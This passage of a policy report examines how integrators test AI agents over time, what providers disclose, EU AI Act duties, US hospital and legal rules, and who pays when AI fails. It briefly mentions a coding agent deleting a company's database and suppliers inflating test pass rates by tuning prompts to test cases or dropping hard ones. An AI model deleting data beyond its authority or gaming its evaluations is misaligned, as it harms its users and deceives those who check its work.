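Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model score each answer. They send low-scoring answers to experts and also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, they would miss errors in answers that the second model scored highly. If the marketplace checked 20 unreviewed refunds a day and found no errors for 30 days, it would have 600 error-free trials.

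### How long does a test result last?

Test results become less informative as the system and its users change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. The agent's reliability changed noticeably even between the firm's three recorded updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its performance was as large as the biggest change seen after an update. The five-week figure is imprecise because it depends on a few abrupt changes in one agent. It is better evidence that test results go out of date than of how often to test.

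The firm used its models under fixed version names, but a supplier can change the model behind a name. An integrator therefore has to repeat some tests on a schedule, even if it knows of no change. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break existing workflows, and so some teams run old models alongside new ones.

The people who score the results can also distort them. Two of micro1's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches. That was more than the agent's total improvement over the period, which Zhang and Esposito put at 0.53 after adjusting for the reviewers. When the stricter reviewer joined, the unadjusted scores stopped rising, so a manager might have concluded that the agent had stopped improving. The marketplace can detect this problem by having two people score some of the same refunds.

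Support tickets about micro1's interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests the improvement was real. The study cannot show that the evaluations caused it, because it had no similar, unevaluated agent for comparison. In Zhang and Esposito's mathematical model, evaluation reduces failures only if the firm can act on the findings, so a marketplace that pays for monitoring also needs someone with the time and authority to fix the system.

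Known changes should trigger a retest immediately. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval method changes, or after a major update to the documents. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot of such retesting that produced 23 alerts, of which eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false. In one case, someone had replaced a structured instruction for a customer-service agent with free text, which made its account look-ups worse. The team reversed the change within hours.

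*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the AgentEval pilot led to 14 changes. It also warns that investigation time was measured differently before and after the pilot began, so any time saved cannot be credited to the tool alone.

Tests go out of date. If the marketplace shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, a test written for the old window will mark correct refusals as wrong. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reduces this problem by looking up the expected values in live systems when each test runs. Someone still has to revise the test if the meaning of a rule changes. New failures should also become tests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* lets experts update or retire obsolete cases, but forbids dropping a failing case just to get a release approved.

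### What organisations do in practice

There is much more advice about testing than evidence that organisations follow it. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no set of test cases with expected answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions on real users. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods said people checked the outputs.

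The researchers collected these data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages may not represent other organisations or current practice. Some teams had good reasons for not building a test set. For example, one agent helped to obtain insurance approvals, and its mistakes showed up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients.

Evidence from healthcare is also thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found many publications calling for clear ownership, reporting and plans for withdrawing models, but little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire them. Rao and colleagues likewise describe best practice as undeveloped and list how often to monitor as an open question.

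Independent testing could spare buyers some of the work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government scheme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* covers a pilot that combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers. NIST has also published a method for calculating the uncertainty in benchmark scores, demonstrated on 22 models, which could help a buyer judge whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

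These schemes can help the marketplace choose a model, but they don't test the marketplace's own prompt, returns policy or clerks. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which UMBC (2026) announced in August, is closer to what an integrator needs because it gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests.

### Can a small firm afford this?

At three minutes each, checking 600 decisions takes 30 hours of staff time and checking 3,000 takes 150. A firm with 20 refund requests a day needs the same number of trials as a firm with 10,000 to demonstrate a given failure rate, so it spends far more staff time on testing per request.

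But the small firm can usually tolerate a higher rate. At 20 requests a day, a 1% failure rate means one error every five days, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate. The firm could also have someone review every decision, which would take 20 minutes a day at one minute each. This argument doesn't apply when a single error can do serious harm. Having fewer patients doesn't justify a higher rate of dangerous prescriptions, so a small clinic needs either strong outside evidence or a person who makes each decision independently.

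Testing can also lose its value if people work towards the score. A supplier paid according to the pass rate can raise it by adjusting the prompt to suit the test cases, dropping difficult ones or narrowing the definition of failure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores could create a false sense of security, and that organisations could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. The marketplace can keep some test cases from its supplier and replace them regularly. It can also compare the scores with a measure the supplier does not control, such as the number of refunds merchants successfully dispute. If the pass rate rises but successful disputes do not fall, the test is probably no longer measuring what matters.

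## Which disclosure and liability rules narrow the gap?

Providers often know more about a system's failures than the integrators who buy it, because they have tested it more. Disclosure rules make providers share some of what they know. Liability rules decide who bears the loss after a failure, which affects how carefully everyone checks the system beforehand.

### What an integrator needs to know

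The refund system described earlier gets 1% of domestic orders wrong and 10% of foreign ones. If the provider discloses only the overall error rate of 1.45%, the marketplace can do little except budget for the losses. With both rates, it can have staff handle the foreign orders, which are 5% of the total, and avoid up to about a third of the errors.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to supply much of this information in the instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what they must contain.

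| What the integrator needs to know | What it can do with the answer | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Check that its own task is included | The intended purpose |
| Conditions tested | Compare them with its own cases | The accuracy reached in testing, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it |
| Error rates by condition | Send the weak categories to staff | Performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate" |
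| Known failures | Add test cases and limits | Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Changes between versions | Retest | Only changes the provider had planned when the system was first assessed |

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions to declare their accuracy and how the provider measured it. But it does not prescribe a measure, so a provider could truthfully declare 90% accuracy for both the erratic agent and the predictable one. An integrator would still have to ask for results from repeated runs.

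### What providers publish

A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and covers the tests and risks of a model or a whole product. Neither has a fixed format, so how useful they are depends on what each company includes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies tended to publish test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may do much worse on an integrator's new cases than it did on the test.

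The averages before and after the fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies. The index also covers more than an integrator needs. One indicator is whether a company publishes a change log, but 34 of the 100 concern how the company built the model, including its energy use. None is specifically about whether a model succeeds every time it repeats the same task.

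Information about agents is scarcer. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 entries on safety. Capability scores had been published for nine of the agents, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute. PocketOS lost its database partly because of a token's permissions and where the backups were stored, and no test of the model alone would cover either.

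Agent platforms for businesses had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, had undergone outside security testing, but the researchers found no published methods or results. They point out that a platform's provider cannot foresee every use of its agents, while the business that sets up an agent cannot inspect the model inside it. Many providers also rely on the business to add safeguards.

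Companies that sell to businesses can be transparent. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in Wan and colleagues' index, all sell mainly to businesses. But they develop their own models, whereas most agent platforms run on someone else's and may not have the information to pass on.

Both indexes rely on public information, but customers may learn more than that. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that model providers increasingly share information privately. This can help a bank with a large contract and its own lawyers, but a small marketplace is more likely to have only the public page. Its merchants would not see the private documents.

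### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer", a term that covers most integrators that use a system in-house. Under *Article 26* of the Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

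A provider's disclosure can therefore create a duty for the integrator. If the instructions limit a hiring tool to applications written in English, an employer that uses it on French ones breaks the rules. If the instructions omit that limit, the employer has no warning, and the provider may have broken the rules instead.

An integrator can also become a system's legal provider, for example by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, the original provider must then tell the integrator about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing. The original provider has neither duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception reasonably spares companies from supporting uses they have forbidden, but it also lets a provider avoid both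 duties with one sentence in its terms. An integrator that overlooks that sentence would have to prove the system's safety without the original provider's help.

Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must also agree in writing on what information the suppliers will share. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) identifies the main difficulty as the Act's failure to specify this information in much detail. An integrator may have a contract with the cloud company that hosts a model but not with the model's developer. An agent may also consult an outside website whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk system depends on it. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw from high-risk uses if the duty is too broad or uncertain. Suppliers have an interest in a narrow duty, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave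 support or input to the project, but the gaps in the chain of contracts are real.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

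Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling more copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without the required instructions. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The same amendments weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The amendments strengthened the Act in one respect, by adding fines for companies that fail to meet Article 25's requirements to share information along the supply chain.

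### US rules for hospitals and lawyers

The United States has had a similar disclosure rule for hospital software, but is about to abolish it. From January 2025, suppliers of certified health record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to provide 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who had paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. A hospital could use these facts to compare the developer's test patients with its own.

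On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes this requirement for "AI model cards". Most of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October. ONC retreated from much of its original plan, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, whereas Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) counted 34 proposed removals. But Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) confirms that the final rule still drops the model card requirement.

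Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a weak reason to abolish a rule less than two years old, because the cards may help even if no one has shown it yet. But the agency's doubt is understandable, since more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, seven months after the requirement began. They may not have read the information, or may have had other reasons to wait. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power.

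Rules for lawyers make the person who uses an AI tool responsible for understanding and checking it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers to gain a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The State Farm lawyer who thought her software verified its own citations would have failed that standard. But the opinion only advises lawyers, and it does not require vendors to explain what their software does.

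Courts have disagreed about whether to add a special rule for AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but declined to adopt it in June 2024, reminding lawyers that existing rules already made them responsible for accuracy. The same court later faced invented citations in Fletcher v. Experian, but a certification rule might not have prevented them, because the lawyer could have signed the certificate without checking.

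UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules in late May to require verification that cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording specifies what the lawyer must check and avoids a weakness of certificates about AI use, which is that a lawyer may not realise a familiar research product now uses AI. Someone still has to compare the citations with real court records, because a false assurance looks the same as a true one.

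### Who pays for a failure?

Liability can make a check worthwhile for a company that would otherwise drop it. In the earlier example, 1% of cases contain an error, each error causes a €500 loss, and a €2 check on each case catches 80% of errors. The check pays for itself only if the company bears at least €250 of each loss (€2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8)). A law that makes the company pay the full €500 therefore gives it a reason to keep the check.

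But this works only if the people harmed make claims. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay €50 per error and again saves money by dropping the check. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a partial refund of C$880, but few people would. Liability is therefore likely to have more effect on injuries than on small overcharges, which a regulator or consumer association may be better placed to pursue.

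The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in a product injures someone or damages their private property or data, the manufacturer must compensate them, even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant still must prove the defect and its link to the harm, though courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule. Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, claimants will have fewer such rules to rely on.

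If a diagnostic tool causes €100,000 of harm to a patient, and a court finds both the model's developer and the company that built the model into the tool liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either. This applies only to parties who are themselves liable, although the website Agent Liability EU states that a claimant can recover from any party in the chain. A hospital that merely used the tool would normally face a separate claim for negligence. The manufacturers still owe the patient the full amount if a doctor also accepted the wrong output. In Benavides, by contrast, the jury's finding that the driver was mostly at fault reduced Tesla's share of the compensation to a third.

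Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the patient, but contracts can shift the cost between businesses. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a business customer at the fees it has paid. If the court puts 60% of the blame for €100,000 in damages on the model's developer, but the contract caps the developer's share at €5,000, the toolmaker pays the remaining €95,000. The toolmaker then has a strong incentive to test the tool but cannot inspect or retrain the model, while the developer, which could do both, has little money at stake.

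Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Defendants can still argue that their system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore gives courts little guidance on how to divide the loss among a provider, an integrator and an end user.

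The European rules leave out many of the failures that have caused trouble so far. In the table, each failure is assumed to happen in the EU with a new product, after both laws begin to apply.

| Failure | AI Act's high-risk duties | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot misstates its refund policy | No | No, because the loss is only financial |
| A lawyer's research tool invents a case | No | No, for the same reason |
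| A driver assistance system hits a stopped car | Mostly no, because separate vehicle law applies | Yes, for injuries caused by a defect |
| A sepsis alert misses a patient | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes, for injuries caused by a defect |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No | No, because the data are for professional use |

For failures outside both laws, the injured party has to rely on contract, consumer or negligence law. The founder of PocketOS, for example, would probably have to start with the terms he accepted from his suppliers.

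Insurance could strengthen the incentive to test, because an insurer can charge a firm less if it shows good test results. But some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An integrator whose policy includes such a clause has more reason to be careful, since it would have to pay any claim for such harm itself. If it cannot pay, however, the injured person may get nothing. Air AI and its owners, for instance, could not pay most of the judgment against them.

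### Do the rules change behaviour?

Some evidence suggests that outside pressure makes companies disclose more. When the transparency index asked companies for reports in 2024, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 40 the next year. AI21 Labs improved from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while Meta went from first to last among the six companies scored in all three years. Even allowing for changes in the index, voluntary openness can evidently disappear quickly.

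Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not. The code may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index measures what providers publish, not whether an integrator read a card and then narrowed a system's use, which would have to happen for disclosure to reduce harm.

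The record for lawyers is also hard to interpret. Charlotin's US entries involving lawyers rose steeply in 2025, after the American Bar Association's opinion and several well-publicised penalties. Those measures did not stop the problem, but AI use was also growing, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen.

The clearest changes followed specific threats. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing when it faced suspension of its dealer licence, and Aesthetify reprogrammed its chatbot to give customers different information after a consumer association complained. It is unknown whether Tesla's drivers now watch the road more closely.

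### Warnings, disclosure, design limits and liability

Critics often object that disclosure mainly moves blame to the user. Ford's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road. Ford could cite that instruction after a crash, but it did not stop the San Antonio driver from looking at his screen. Under the AI Act, a longer list of limitations likewise gives deployers more instructions that they might fail to follow. A provider worried about lawsuits could list every conceivable failure and leave the integrator to guess which ones matter.

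The objection is strong against vague warnings but weaker against measured error rates. The marketplace can't act on "This system may make mistakes", but if it knows the error rate on foreign orders is 10%, it can send those orders to staff. Disclosure is therefore more useful to an integrator, which can redesign its workflow, than to a customer in a chat window or a driver at 70 mph. Limits built into the product protect customers and drivers better than disclosure does.

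The NTSB (2026) has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would tie a driver assistance system's top speed to what the whole system can handle. Such a limit protects people who never read the manual, as a payment cap does in a refund system. But someone has to know where to set the limit, and one that is too strict blocks useful work. The request is only a recommendation, and the NTSB recently closed three of its 2017 recommendations on crash data and reporting after judging the response to be "unacceptable action".

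Legal databases offer a small example of combining a warning with a design limit. When Judge Castel attached the invented Varghese opinion to his ruling in Mata, Westlaw and Lexis imported its text, with links that led to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. They now put a notice above decisions that discuss invented citations and try to remove the links from those citations, which helps even when a reader overlooks the notice. According to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited Varghese by June 2026, in its ruling on the lawyer in Fletcher. This is weak evidence that the measures worked, because few lawyers would knowingly have cited the case anyway.

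Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the company, which may know better than a regulator what would work. The main objection to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, is that it can deter useful adoption. Suppose a hospital alert prevents €1 million of harm to patients each year, causes €300,000 of harm when staff rely on it too much, and saves the hospital €100,000. If the hospital must pay for the harm caused and gets no credit for the harm prevented, it loses €200,000 a year and switches the alert off. Patients are then €700,000 worse off. Making the alert's manufacturer pay instead does not help if the manufacturer adds €300,000 to the price.

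The EU directive reduces this danger by making manufacturers liable only for defective products, so a manufacturer would not owe compensation merely because a reasonably safe alert missed a case. A negligence rule would also let a careful hospital keep using the alert, but the injured patients would then bear the €300,000 unless someone else compensated them.

The objection is weaker for a refund chatbot, because the company that installs it also gets most of the benefit. If the chatbot saves €500 a day in wages and its errors cost customers €300, the company can compensate them and still save €200. If the errors cost €700, liability will lead the company to improve the chatbot or withdraw it. Without liability, the company could keep saving €500 a day while its customers lost €700.
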